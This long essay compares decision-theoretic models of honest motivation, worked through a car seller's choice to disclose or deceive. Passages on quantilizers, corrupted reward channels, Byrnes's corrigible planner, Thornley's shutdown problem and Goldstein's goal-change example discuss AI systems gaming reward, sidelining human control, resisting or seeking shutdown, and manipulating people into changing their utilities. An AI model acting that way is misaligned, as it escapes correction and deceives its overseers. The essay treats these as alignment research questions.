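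*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, also gives habits a place of their own. Its agents choose plans that they expect to lead to the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. In the usual notation, the probability of a plan π is proportional to

E(π)·exp(−γ·G(π))

Here G, the *expected free energy*, is low for plans that do well on these two counts, γ has the same role as β, and E is a habit term that the agent can learn by counting how often it has followed each plan. This is the same formula with −G in place of the value, so high stakes outweigh the habit in the same way. The main difference is what the agent wants. In variant C, where the seller is unsure whether the car has been in an accident, checking the service records would appeal to her partly because it would settle the question.

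### Sampling from the best part of a default

A *quantilizer* limits how much deliberation can raise the probability of a rare act. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the procedure as ranking the options by expected utility and drawing one from the top fraction of a base distribution, which represents the agent's default behaviour. If the fraction is 10 per cent, the agent picks at random from the best tenth of that distribution, with each option's chance proportional to its probability under the default.

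Deceiving is more profitable than disclosing, so the seller's 1 per cent chance of deceiving ranks first. Disclosing makes up the other 9 percentage points of the best tenth, so she deceives 1 time in 10. In general, no act becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was by default, so the average harm is at most the default's average harm divided by f. If each deception costs a buyer 10, the default costs buyers an average of 0.1 per sale, and the quantilizing seller costs them at most 1.

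Unlike the exponential formula, this bound holds however large the gain from lying. But the seller also lies 1 time in 10 for an extra cent, and no more often to save a life, because a quantilizer ignores how much better one option is than another. Most people would want an honest person to take the size of that difference into account.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The comparison assumes that the heap is mostly sound, and the paper asks where such trusted distributions come from. It also warns that lowering f may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. For example, the seller deceives 10 per cent of buyers when f is 10 per cent, half of them when f is 2 per cent, and all of them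 when f is 1 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a robot whose reward readings are wrong in some places. In one example, only the shower gives inflated readings. A robot that seeks the highest reading stays in the shower. The quantilizing robot visits every state, lists those with readings above a threshold, and settles in one of them at random. If 1 state in 100 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the robot's average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states shrinks. The method works better when good states are common, since otherwise the shower could be most of the list.

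### Habit and planning in the two-step task

Psychologists have their own version of this mixture, in which habits consist of learned values. A *model-based* learner works out where each act leads and what that result is worth. A *model-free* learner only keeps a running estimate of each act's value in each situation. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) gives the example of a model-free agent that expects an act to be worth 1.3, receives 2.0, and raises its estimate to 1.5. The agent also treats gaining access to a valuable act as a reward, so value spreads backwards along a chain of acts. It therefore learns good first steps without knowing what they lead to.

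Cushman illustrates the difference between habit and planning with rats that learned to press a lever for food. When experimenters feed such a rat until it loses interest in food and then return it to the lever, it sometimes starts pressing again. A planner would not press, because it would see that the lever leads only to unwanted food. Under other conditions rats do stop pressing, which suggests that they can learn in both ways.

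Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised the *two-step task* to measure the mixture of habit and planning in people. Each of 17 participants completed up to 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two Tibetan characters, which were meant to be meaningless to them. One character led to one pair of options 70 per cent of the time and to a second pair otherwise, while the other character did the reverse. Participants then chose an option from the pair they had reached and won either money or nothing. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

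Suppose the left character usually leads to a pink pair and the right one to a blue pair. A participant chooses left, gets the blue pair instead, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because choosing left was followed by a win. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, because the blue pair now looks better and right usually leads to it.

The researchers fitted a weighted average of the two values:

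Q(a) = w·Q_plan(a) + (1 − w)·Q_habit(a)

Q_plan(left) = 0.7 × (value of the best pink option) + 0.3 × (value of the best blue option)

If the best pink option is worth 0.4 and the best blue one 0.6, planning gives left 0.46 and right 0.54. If the habit values are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, then with a w of 0.39 left scores about 0.55 and right about 0.45, so the participant leans towards left. She would lean towards right only if w were above about 0.71.

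The median estimate of w was 0.39, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether they had arrived by the common or the rare route, as planning predicts. People also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* likewise describes a choice rule that takes the previous choice into account. The tendency to repeat a choice resembles a default policy more than the model-free values do, because it depends on what the person did and not on the result.

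People don't have a single fixed value of w. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a more recent estimate, which averages 0.63 in people with alcohol use disorder and has no significant link to the severity of the disorder. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gives people little reason to plan. A later version rewards planning more.

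It's less clear that the task separates habit from planning at all. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that small changes to the task's design can make purely model-free agents produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning. In 2020, they reported the opposite problem. An agent who only plans, but misunderstands how the task works, can look like a mixture of the two. Someone who suspects that the left character is lucky today, for example, will stay with it after a win because of that suspicion, not out of habit. When the researchers explained the task more thoroughly, participants chose almost entirely by planning. A fitted w of 0.39 may then partly reflect participants' confusion about the task.

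Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that people care about acts apart from outcomes. Both values in the formula are estimates of future money, and nobody supposes that the participants valued the Tibetan characters for their own sake. The habit value took less computation and was less accurate, but it served the same goal. Cushman accepts that value ultimately represents reward in both kinds of learning. He distinguishes them by saying that a planner chooses an act because of the result it expects, while a model-free learner's value for the act doesn't refer to any result, although past results produced it.

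### Aversion to harmless acts

Cushman proposes that many moral aversions are values of this kind. A child who pushes another child sees tears and gets a scolding, and after enough repetitions pushing feels bad in itself. The feeling then persists even when pushing would do no harm or would do some good. He offers this account to replace the older contrast between emotion and reason, because both ways of choosing need information about the situation and something to make one option feel better than another.

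*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third influence, a built-in *Pavlovian* reflex to hold back when something bad seems likely. The values from planning, habit and reflex add up, and the total determines the probability of each act. Suppose planning gives a lie a value of 4, habit −3 and reflex −2. The total is −1, and in the simplest version of the formula the seller lies 27 per cent of the time. Crockett also suggests that people could learn to dislike acts they have never performed, either from watching others or because planning trains habit by running through imaginary cases.

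Reflex can also distort planning. On Crockett's account, people tend to stop following a line of thought once it reaches something awful. If a death is a side effect of saving five people, they can leave the death out of their calculation and still count the rescue. If the death is the means of saving them, the rescue comes later in the same line of thought, so they leave that out too. An agent who weighs only outcomes but stops planning early in this way would appear to follow a rule against using people as means.

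*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether acts can be aversive without any bad outcome by having people carry out pretend violence. Participants hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), struck a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that nobody would be hurt. A second group watched someone else perform these acts, and a third performed similar but innocent ones, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. If people dislike only the thought of the victim's pain, watching should be as unpleasant as doing.

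The researchers measured blood vessel resistance, which rises under some kinds of stress. Before the acts, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do something innocent. The difference between performing and watching was significant, though only at the 5 per cent level.

The findings warrant some caution. The study recruited 108 people, but equipment failures and other problems removed 33 of them from the physiological analysis. Performers and watchers differed in how their blood vessels responded but reported similar distress afterwards. Pointing a gun at a stranger is also ruder and more embarrassing than slicing cardboard or watching someone else point the gun, so participants may have been reacting to how they looked. The comparison with innocent acts can't rule this out. Only one participant declined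 to perform any of the acts, so any aversion the others felt was too weak to stop them once they knew that nobody would be hurt.

Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguished a dislike of harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, from a dislike of seeing people hurt. Dislike of the acts better predicted how people judged harmful acts by others. McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017), in *Killing for the greater good*, had 222 students choose in virtual reality whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Skin measurements showed more arousal when the sacrifice required physical force, and more aroused students were less likely to go through with it. But a test of whether arousal explained the effect of physical force on their choices was not significant. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020),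 in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to spare others from harm than when learning to spare themselves.

The most direct challenge comes from Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Participants made choices in 13 realistic dilemmas and saw how each turned out. Following the moral rule always ended well for some participants, while breaking it for the greater good always ended well for others. Participants changed their choices accordingly, but not how they felt about harmless pretend violence (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). In the computational models, model-free learning best described only an estimated 4 to 13 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment and condition. Most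 seemed to learn which choices or ways of deciding were likely to have good consequences.

This shows that people can change how much they rely on rules without changing their feelings about acts. It doesn't refute Cushman's account of where those feelings come from, since 13 imaginary cases could hardly undo what someone learned over a childhood. The account explains flinching from violence better than it explains moral rules in general. An honest seller who plays a crook on stage may feel a twinge, though she breaks no rule. Signing an order for torture breaks a rule against torture, but Cushman and colleagues point out that it may cause no flinch, because writing one's name has none of the features that people have learned to associate with a victim's distress.

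### Whether a habit is a desire

The rat that presses a lever for food it doesn't want is a poor example of wanting to press levers. Many human habits are like this. A man who has moved house drives towards his old address and is annoyed when he notices. He did not want to go there, even though he drove for ten minutes exactly as if he did. Other habits are welcome. The seller may notice that she told the buyer about the gearbox without thinking, and be glad that she is someone who does this.

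A default policy can't represent the difference, because both people can have the same q and the same β. We can't infer it from their choices either, because Shah's construction showed that any policy maximises something, so one could always describe the driver as wanting to visit his old street. Devaluation, as in the rat experiment, can't tell them apart either. If the government stopped punishing dishonest sellers, someone honest from habit might go on disclosing faults for years, as would someone honest from conviction.

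What distinguishes them is how they would treat the habit if they could change it. The standard formula has an answer to this, but an unwelcome one. The best score the seller can reach with a given default is (1/β)·ln Z, where Z is the sum of q(a)·exp(β·U(a)) over all her possible acts. In the original car sale with β at 1, this is

ln(0.99·e⁶ + 0.01·e¹⁰) ≈ 6.43

If she could replace her habit with a default of always deceiving, her score would be 10. She would therefore give up as much as 3.57 points for a pill that removed her habit of honesty. The formula treats every habit like the driver's, as something to get rid of whenever it prevents a better outcome.

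She might still keep the habit because she distrusts her own calculations. If she tends to overlook the risk of lawsuits and angry customers when she is tempted to lie, a default of honesty may earn her more in the long run than case-by-case planning. She does endorse the habit, but only for its results, so she would take the pill if someone convinced her that her calculations were reliable.

The model can represent someone who would refuse the pill even then only if it includes another term, the value the agent places on the default itself. If being disposed to deceive counted for −5, taking the pill would leave the seller with 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6.43 she has now, so she would refuse it. The driver would place zero or negative value on his old route. One could estimate this term separately from the habit by asking people what they would give up to keep or lose a disposition, or by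 observing which habits they try to break. In this model, the seller mentions the gearbox without thinking because of her habit, and she doesn't try to stop because she values being disposed that way.

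## Several motives that bargain or take turns

The models described so far start from the seller's interest in results and add something to it, such as a penalty, a filter or a habit. Another approach scores every plan separately on each of her motives and then combines the scores. Such a model treats her wish for profit and her wish to be honest on equal terms, and her choice depends on how it combines their scores.

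### Sums, products and vetoes

In the car sale, suppose disclosure scores 6 and deception 10 under the profit motive, as before, while disclosure scores 10 and deception 1 under the honesty motive.

| | Disclose | Deceive for 10 | Deceive for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Honesty | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| Product | 60 | 10 | 20 |

A seller who adds the scores discloses in the original sale but lies if lying brings in 20. Adding the scores is equivalent to giving deception an act value of −9, the difference between the two honesty scores. A seller who multiplies the scores discloses in both cases and lies only for a profit above 60. Under a rule of *unanimity*, one option beats another only if it is better by one motive's scores and no worse by the other's. Neither disclosure nor deception then beats the other, however profitable deception is.

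Adding requires the two motives' scores to share a unit. If we marked honesty out of 100 instead of 10, disclosure would get 100 and deception 10, and the seller who adds would refuse to lie for 20, because disclosure would total 106 and deception 30. Multiplying needs no common unit, because marking honesty out of 100 multiplies both products by 10, but it needs a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to both honesty scores, they become 20 and 11, and deceiving for 20 scores 220 against 120 for disclosure. Utilities from the expected-utility theorem have an arbitrary unit and zero, so they support neither rule without a further assumption. Unanimity uses only each motive's own ranking and needs no comparison between motives, but it leaves many choices undecided.

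Bargaining theory, which also uses a product, sets the zero at what each party gets if they fail to agree. For the seller, failure to agree might mean no sale, which earns nothing but is presumably as honest as disclosure. Deception then has a negative honesty score. Since no party to a bargain accepts less than it would get without one, this seller never deceives, however large the profit. The choice of zero can therefore change a model that allows deception for enough profit into one that forbids it.

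Multiplying can also make the seller prefer tossing a coin between lying and disclosing to doing either for certain. If lying brings in 20, the coin toss gives her an average profit of 13 and an average honesty score of 5.5. Their product is 71.5, compared with 60 for disclosing and 20 for lying. She does best by lying about a third of the time. This preference for randomising violates Independence, which implies that a mixture of two options is never better than both of them.

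A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the problem is general. Suppose the seller and each of her motives satisfy the conditions of the expected-utility theorem. If she is also indifferent between any two options that score equally on every motive, her overall score must be a weighted sum of the motives' scores. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) applied this to committees and noted that it doesn't determine the weights. A committee that ignores one member completely can still satisfy the theorem.

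### A planner that scores two concepts

Byrnes sketched an agent of this type in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). It is an AI system that rates how well each possible plan fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two ratings, perhaps by a weighted average, and carries out a plan that does well on both.

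For example, suppose a plan that sidelines people scores a perfect 1 for fit with the paperclip concept and 0.2 for fit with the control concept, while a more modest plan scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the modest plan wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If paperclips have a weight of 0.7 and control has 0.3, the plan that sidelines people wins by 0.76 to 0.62.

The paperclip concept amounts to a ranking of final states, but the control concept doesn't. An AI could make sure that humans *ultimately wind up* in control by taking power now and returning it much later, but humans would not have remained in control. Byrnes compares the control concept to the idea of going to a football game, which includes what one does on the way, what happens there and what one expects afterwards. Likewise, if the seller lies to a buyer today and confesses next year, the buyer ends up knowing the truth, but she hasn't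 dealt honestly with him.

Unlike a filter, a rating can also give a true but misleading statement a middling score for honesty.

The method depends on the concepts still making sense in unfamiliar cases. Suppose the seller moves her business online and describes the gearbox fault on a page that buyers almost never open. She has disclosed the fault, but the buyer doesn't know about it. In ordinary sales, the buyer learns of a fault when the seller discloses it, so she may never have needed a concept of honesty that distinguishes disclosing a fault from making sure the buyer knows. A planner that searches widely for profitable plans with high honesty scores is likely to find many cases like this.

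Byrnes suggests that an AI could notice when a plan fits some of the associations that make up a concept but not others, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He says this doesn't answer the question, which he considers important, hard and open. He also isn't sure that "the humans will remain in control" is the right concept, and considers adding others, such as "I'm being helpful".

Byrnes is more confident that the agent would not deliberately remove its second motive, because a plan to do so would score badly on keeping humans in control. The agent might still remove it by accident. Byrnes also later worried that one motive would override the other.

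### Preferences with gaps

A committee that requires unanimity has *incomplete preferences*. For some pairs of options, it has no preference, and it still has none if one option gets slightly better. An agent who is indifferent between two options, by contrast, will prefer either one if it improves slightly. The seller's committee prefers disclosing with a repair voucher, which earns 7, to disclosing without one, which earns 6. It has no preference between deceiving and either of these.

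John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* argues that such preferences are consistent. Its example is a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change, so they keep whichever of the two pizzas they already have. Nobody can charge them for a series of trades that ends where it began, because they never agree to a trade that either of them dislikes. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza.

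The construction also covers preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. We can describe her by treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. She can never move directly from one to the other, so her choices never reveal a preference between them. A past promise can be part of the state in the same way.

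Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee in most situations. In the discussion of the post, he adds that a veto seems a good model of people who face trade-offs between sacred values. The model fits reluctance to trade better than it fits honesty. The committee keeps whatever plan the seller already has, whether that is to disclose the fault or to deceive the buyer. If she has no plan yet, the model doesn't determine what she does. An honest person, by contrast, prefers not to lie, whatever she had planned.

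A commenter on *Why Subagents?* also pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that the results depend more on the veto than on the number of members. In an example the commenter credits to Andrew Critch, one part of a person wants to work and another wants to see friends. If neglecting her friends leads to burnout, the wish for friendship can in effect stop her work. She then moves from work to burnout, from burnout to friendship, and finally to a life with both. Her preferences have no gaps, although she still has two parts. If we allow any rule for combining the parts, a committee can reproduce almost any pattern of choices, so the model predicts little until we specify the rule.

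### A money pump against gaps

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences miss opportunities and therefore have a reason to complete their preferences. Their example is two people choosing a pizza, but the same argument applies to the car seller.

Suppose a dealership gives the seller a sales script. She starts with the plain script, which discloses the fault and earns 6. The dealership then offers to swap it for a deceptive script, which earns 10. If she accepts, it will offer to swap that script for the voucher script, which discloses the fault and earns 7. No buyer hears anything until the swaps are over.

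1. At the first offer, the honesty member vetoes the deceptive script.
2. The offer of the voucher script therefore never comes.
3. The seller discloses the fault and earns 6, although two swaps would have let her disclose it and earn 7.

Even if the seller made the first swap, the profit member would veto the second, because it lowers her profit from 10 to 7. The members could solve this with a contract under which each gives up one veto. The seller would then accept both swaps and end up with the voucher script, which is more profitable and just as honest.

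If the offers are uncertain, the contract may have to be random. Suppose the seller starts with the plain script half the time and the deceptive script half the time. Whenever she has the plain script, the dealership offers the deceptive one, but it offers the voucher script only a quarter of the time to someone who has the deceptive script. If the honesty member gave up its veto completely, the seller would deceive more buyers than before. So the members agree that she will accept the first swap with probability 1/3, and always accept the second. She now holds the deceptive script with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 when the offer of the voucher script may come. A quarter of that goes to the voucher script, so she ends up with

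- the plain script one third of the time, down from one half
- the deceptive script half the time, as before
- the voucher script one sixth of the time, up from zero.

The only change is that the voucher script has replaced some of the plain scripts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of those two. They also argue that agents that can make such contracts keep making them until they have an ordinary utility function.

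The post lists several weak points in the argument. The members care about future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they vote on swaps. They also need to agree on how likely each offer is, and the value of holding a script changes as time runs out. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader objects that some steps are irreversible, so two people who each want to survive can't trade through a state in which one of them is dead. Wentworth replies that such an agent would be indifferent to filling the gap, because the new preference would never affect a trade.

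This objection matters a great deal for rules about acts. The seller could safely hold the deceptive script between swaps only because she hadn't used it yet. Once she has deceived a buyer, no later swap can undo it. So an honest person who refuses a deceptive step, even one that would lead back to honesty, may be giving up nothing she wanted.

### Planning ahead, and the offer to fill the gap

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the pump works only against agents who consider one swap at a time. A seller who looks ahead sees that she could end up with the plain, deceptive or voucher script. She rejects any plan that leaves her with the plain script, because the voucher script is better. She has no preference between the other two and may choose either. Thornley adds that a seller who doesn't look ahead never learns what she missed, so she has no reason to change her preferences.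 Someone else, such as a designer, could still foresee the loss and change her preferences for her.

Another pump works in the opposite direction. The dealership offers to swap the plain script for the deceptive one, and then the deceptive one for a disclosure script that earns only 5. At each step the seller has no preference against the swap, so she may accept both and lose 1. Thornley proposes that she remember what she has turned down and never choose anything worse than it. This makes her a resolute chooser, but her plan only settles choices between options where she has no preference. An agent with cyclic preferences would sometimes have to follow its plan against its current preference.

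Sami Petersen formalized this idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which builds on Bradley's argument in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. With suitable planning, the result also holds under uncertainty.

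Jeremy Gillen raised a different objection in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*. He asked what an agent with gaps would do if it could fill them, or commit itself to a pattern of choices, before the first offer. Suppose, for illustration, that the offer of the voucher script follows the first swap half the time. The seller accepts the first swap with probability 1/2 and, when the offer comes, accepts the second with probability 1/2. She could instead commit to accepting the first with probability 3/4 and always accepting the second.

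| Final script | Without the commitment | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 25% |
| Deceptive | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Voucher | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The commitment moves a quarter of the probability from the plain script to the voucher script and changes nothing else. She should be willing to pay a little for it, so someone can charge her for the chance to change how she chooses.

This argument assumes that she compares gambles by how likely each final result is. She might instead compare their results on heads, and then their results on tails. Suppose one gamble gives her the plain script on heads and the deceptive script on tails, while a second gives her the deceptive script on heads and the voucher script on tails. She has no preference between the two results on heads, or between the two on tails, so on this comparison it may seem that she can choose either gamble. If she compares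 by likelihood, the second gamble is better, because both give a half chance of the deceptive script, and she prefers the second gamble's half chance of the voucher script to the first's half chance of the plain script. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that in cases of this type rationality requires preferring the gamble with the better chances.

Gillen later withdrew most of his objection, though he was only about 80 per cent sure of his new view. He had mistakenly thought that the rule sometimes leaves the agent with the worse option. A seller who ranks whole plans from the start, including plans to randomise, would never adopt the pattern in the left-hand column. The commitment couldn't improve her choices, so she wouldn't pay for it.

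He then raised the opposite worry, that after she picks a plan nobody can distinguish her from an agent with complete preferences. Thornley answered with an agent that trades one thing for another, trades back, and then refuses an improved version of what it has just given up. An agent that regarded the original two as equally good would accept the improvement. Gillen replied that an agent that had preferred the first thing all along could make the same choices by taking a detour through the second. This disagreement is partly about what to observe. A maximiser with the right utility function could make any single run of choices, so to find a gap we have to see what the agent does in many separate situations. For example, it might always choose the voucher script over the plain one, but sometimes choose deception over each of them and sometimes refuse it.

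Petersen makes a similar point with a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the water was equally acceptable when it set off. He also shows that agents that don't know which choices are coming never fill all the gaps in their preferences, however many choices they face, and fill none if no new options appear.

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of designing AI systems that are useful but don't resist being switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training agents with incomplete preferences that lack any preference between histories of different lengths. If an agent's preferences are complete, making a longer history slightly better can give it a reason to resist shutdown, and making a shorter one slightly better can give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent has a gap between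 the two histories, neither change creates a preference, so it won't give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely. It can still prefer doing its job well to doing it badly when the histories are the same length.

The proposal still works only if the gap lasts. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because with different ones they would make choices that they now consider worse. But filling a gap doesn't lead to any such choice. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley calls this a serious limitation and says he hasn't found a way around it. Likewise, if the seller has no preference between disclosing and deceiving, her preferences give her no reason to resist becoming someone who prefers to deceive.

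### Motives that depend on the situation

*Shard theory*, an account of human values from AI safety researchers, holds that different situations activate different motives, whereas a committee always has the same members. A *shard* is a tendency that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations trigger. A simple one is grabbing a lollipop on sight. As a person's understanding of the world grows, the same tendency can make her favour a plan that leads to a lollipop in the next room, or a career that pays for many lollipops. When several shards are active at once, they pull her towards different plans.

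The simplest way to write this down is to let the weights in the sum depend on the situation:

score of a plan in situation s = a(s) × profit + b(s) × honesty

Suppose both weights are 1 when the seller is facing the buyer. Disclosure then scores 16 and deception 11, so she discloses. Alone in the office with the month's sales figures, she hardly thinks of the buyer, and the weight on honesty drops to 0.3. Disclosure now scores 6 + 3 = 9 and deception 10 + 0.3 = 10.3, so she plans to deceive him. Some people behave this way, and a sum with fixed weights can't describe them. The shifting weights can also make her waste money. For example, she might pay for a false service record while she is in the office, then pay to have it destroyed when the buyer arrives.

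If the weights can take any value in any situation, the equation fits every possible pattern of choices, as a utility function over whole histories does. To predict her choices, it would have to specify in advance which features of a situation activate honesty and how past rewards determine its strength. Shard theory describes both informally, but no agreed set of equations specifies them. The models of habit and planning in the two-step task are narrower, but they use definite learning rules that experiments can show to be wrong.

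The basic theory also has trouble explaining people who change their behaviour because of an argument. Someone who has eaten pork all her life may stop after reading that pigs are sentient, even though her new conviction has not yet been rewarded. One response is to add a planner that tries to satisfy as many of a person's tendencies as possible. But some of these tendencies are only reactions to a situation, so the planner has to decide what goal each one implies. A man who flinches at spiders may conclude that he dislikes them, or that he has a fear he'd like to get rid of.

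People can make the same choice about their moral habits. Someone brought up never to lie may treat honesty as a value in itself, which gives her a rule-based part, or as a useful way of making people happy, which makes her an outcome-based agent with a convenient habit. If this is right, her upbringing and behaviour may not determine which kind of agent she is until she has thought about it, and two people with the same habits could reach different conclusions.

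### Bargains, trust and later selves

All the rules for combining scores take the scores as given, but in a group of people, each member can exaggerate how much she cares. *Coalitional agency* is a research proposal that treats one agent as a group of smaller agents and looks for ways of deciding that don't reward such exaggeration. The usual example is "I cut, you choose", in which one person divides a cake and the other picks the first piece. The person who cuts has a reason to make the pieces equal, and neither has to trust what the other says about her appetite.

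Weighted sums work less well when Alice and Bob each value every cake equally, however many they already have. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cakes. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and the slightest bribe could decide it. They could toss a coin for all the cakes, but the loser would want to back out.

Defenders of sums have a good reply to part of this. If some cakes are cheaper to make for Alice and others for Bob, a suitably weighted sum gives each cake to the person for whom it is cheaper to make, and both can expect to gain. More generally, any bargain that leaves no room for mutual gain maximises some weighted sum. But the reply assumes that the parties can foresee the relevant cases and enforce the bargain. When they can't, each may sensibly insist on keeping some power, even if some of their decisions then conflict.

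One motive can in effect deceive another within the same person, as the seller in variant C shows. With a penalty of 5, she would make the statement about accidents only if she thought the chance of its being false was at most 20 per cent. If an impartial mechanic would put that chance at 30 per cent, but her wish for the sale leads her to estimate 10, she makes the statement even though her penalty for lying is unchanged. A model of an honest person may therefore need to keep her wish for profit from distorting her beliefs, as well as give honesty enough weight.

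Bargaining can also take place between what a person wants now and what she will want later. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a theory by Richard Pettigrew on which an agent maximises a weighted average of its present and future utilities. In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each of which it values at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000 on both its present and future utility functions. If it lets people change its goal to staples, which its future self will value at 10 each, it will make 500 staples. That result is worth 500 on its present utility function and 5,000 on its future one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, so the AI agrees to the change. An agent that maximised only its present utility would compare 1,000 with 500 and refuse.

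Goldstein notes that the same reasoning gives the AI an incentive to *sweeten* its own utilities. It could adopt a utility function that gives 10 points for each paperclip, or manipulate people into giving it such a function. The problem of common units arises again here, between the AI's earlier and later selves.

The seller would face it if someone offered her a pill that removed her honesty motive and made her value each unit of profit five times as much. She would then deceive the buyer for a profit of 10. By the sum of her present motives this is worth 11, but her future self would score it 50. With equal weights, the average is 30.5, which is well above the 16 she gets by staying as she is and disclosing, so she takes the pill. Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to future selves whose values differ more from one's present ones. To make the seller refuse, the weight w of her future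 self has to satisfy

(1 − w) × 11 + w × 50 < 16

which means that w must be below about 13 per cent. If a stronger pill made her value profit ten times as much, the limit would fall to about 6 per cent. The weight therefore has to shrink as the promised satisfaction grows, or some pill will always be strong enough to buy her honesty.

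## Preferences over statements, counterfactuals and descriptions

A seller who doesn't want to deceive the buyer can say what she would hate to be true, but she can't describe a complete state of the world in which it is true. Models that start from preferences over complete outcomes or histories must derive her attitude to lying from those preferences. Several other theories attach value directly to statements, including statements about what would have happened, or to the words people use to describe their options.

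### How desirable a statement is

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory in which all of an agent's attitudes concern *propositions*, which are what statements such as "I deceive the buyer" or "it will rain tomorrow" express. Each proposition has a probability and a *desirability*, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. If A and B can't both be true, then

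Des(A or B) = [Des(A)·P(A) + Des(B)·P(B)] / P(A or B)

The desirability of "A or B" is therefore an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

In the car sale, suppose deception earns 10 and the seller counts the lie itself as −5. "I deceive the buyer and he never finds out" then has a desirability of 5. If he does find out, he gets a refund that wipes out her profit, so that version is worth −5. She thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that she will deceive him without his finding out, and a 2 per cent chance that she will deceive him and he will find out. So

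Des(I deceive the buyer) = (5 × 0.08 − 5 × 0.02) / 0.10 = 3

Disclosure is worth 6, so she discloses. If the sale is certain, "I sell the car" has a desirability of 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9 = 5.7.

The lie counts here without a separate act value only because it already lowers the value of each specific way of deceiving the buyer. The formula takes the 5 as given, but it does exclude some attitudes. A seller can't rank "I deceive the buyer" below both "I deceive him and he finds out" and "I deceive him and he doesn't", because a proposition is never worse than the worst way it could come true.

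Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities, for example by whether the buyer is a mechanic instead of by whether he finds out. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, count this as an advantage over the better-known theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's theory needs states of the world whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does, and consequences that specify everything she cares about. People can rarely describe their choices this way.

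For example, suppose the seller can give a quick honest talk or a patient one. If the buyer recommends her to his friends, the sale is worth 20 either way. If he doesn't, the quick talk is worth 6 and the patient one 5. Someone who compares the talks only in the case where their values differ will choose the quick one. But if the patient talk has a 50 per cent chance of earning a recommendation and the quick one 10 per cent, Jeffrey's formula ranks the patient talk higher, at 12.5 to 7.4.

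The same feature has a familiar drawback. Desirability measures how welcome a statement would be as news, not how good the effects of making it true would be. Suppose having loyal customers makes sellers more willing to be honest, so honesty is a sign of having loyal customers. Disclosing the fault would then be welcome evidence that the seller has loyal customers, even though it wouldn't bring her any.

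### Events before worlds

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for starting from propositions in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He objects to what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. If the seller dislikes lying, such a function would have to detect lies from the positions of particles. On Demski's view, an agent can value tables or lies as directly as quarks, because preferences concern whatever the agent can think about. A complete world would be an event that leaves nothing unspecified, and the mathematics doesn't require any such event to exist.

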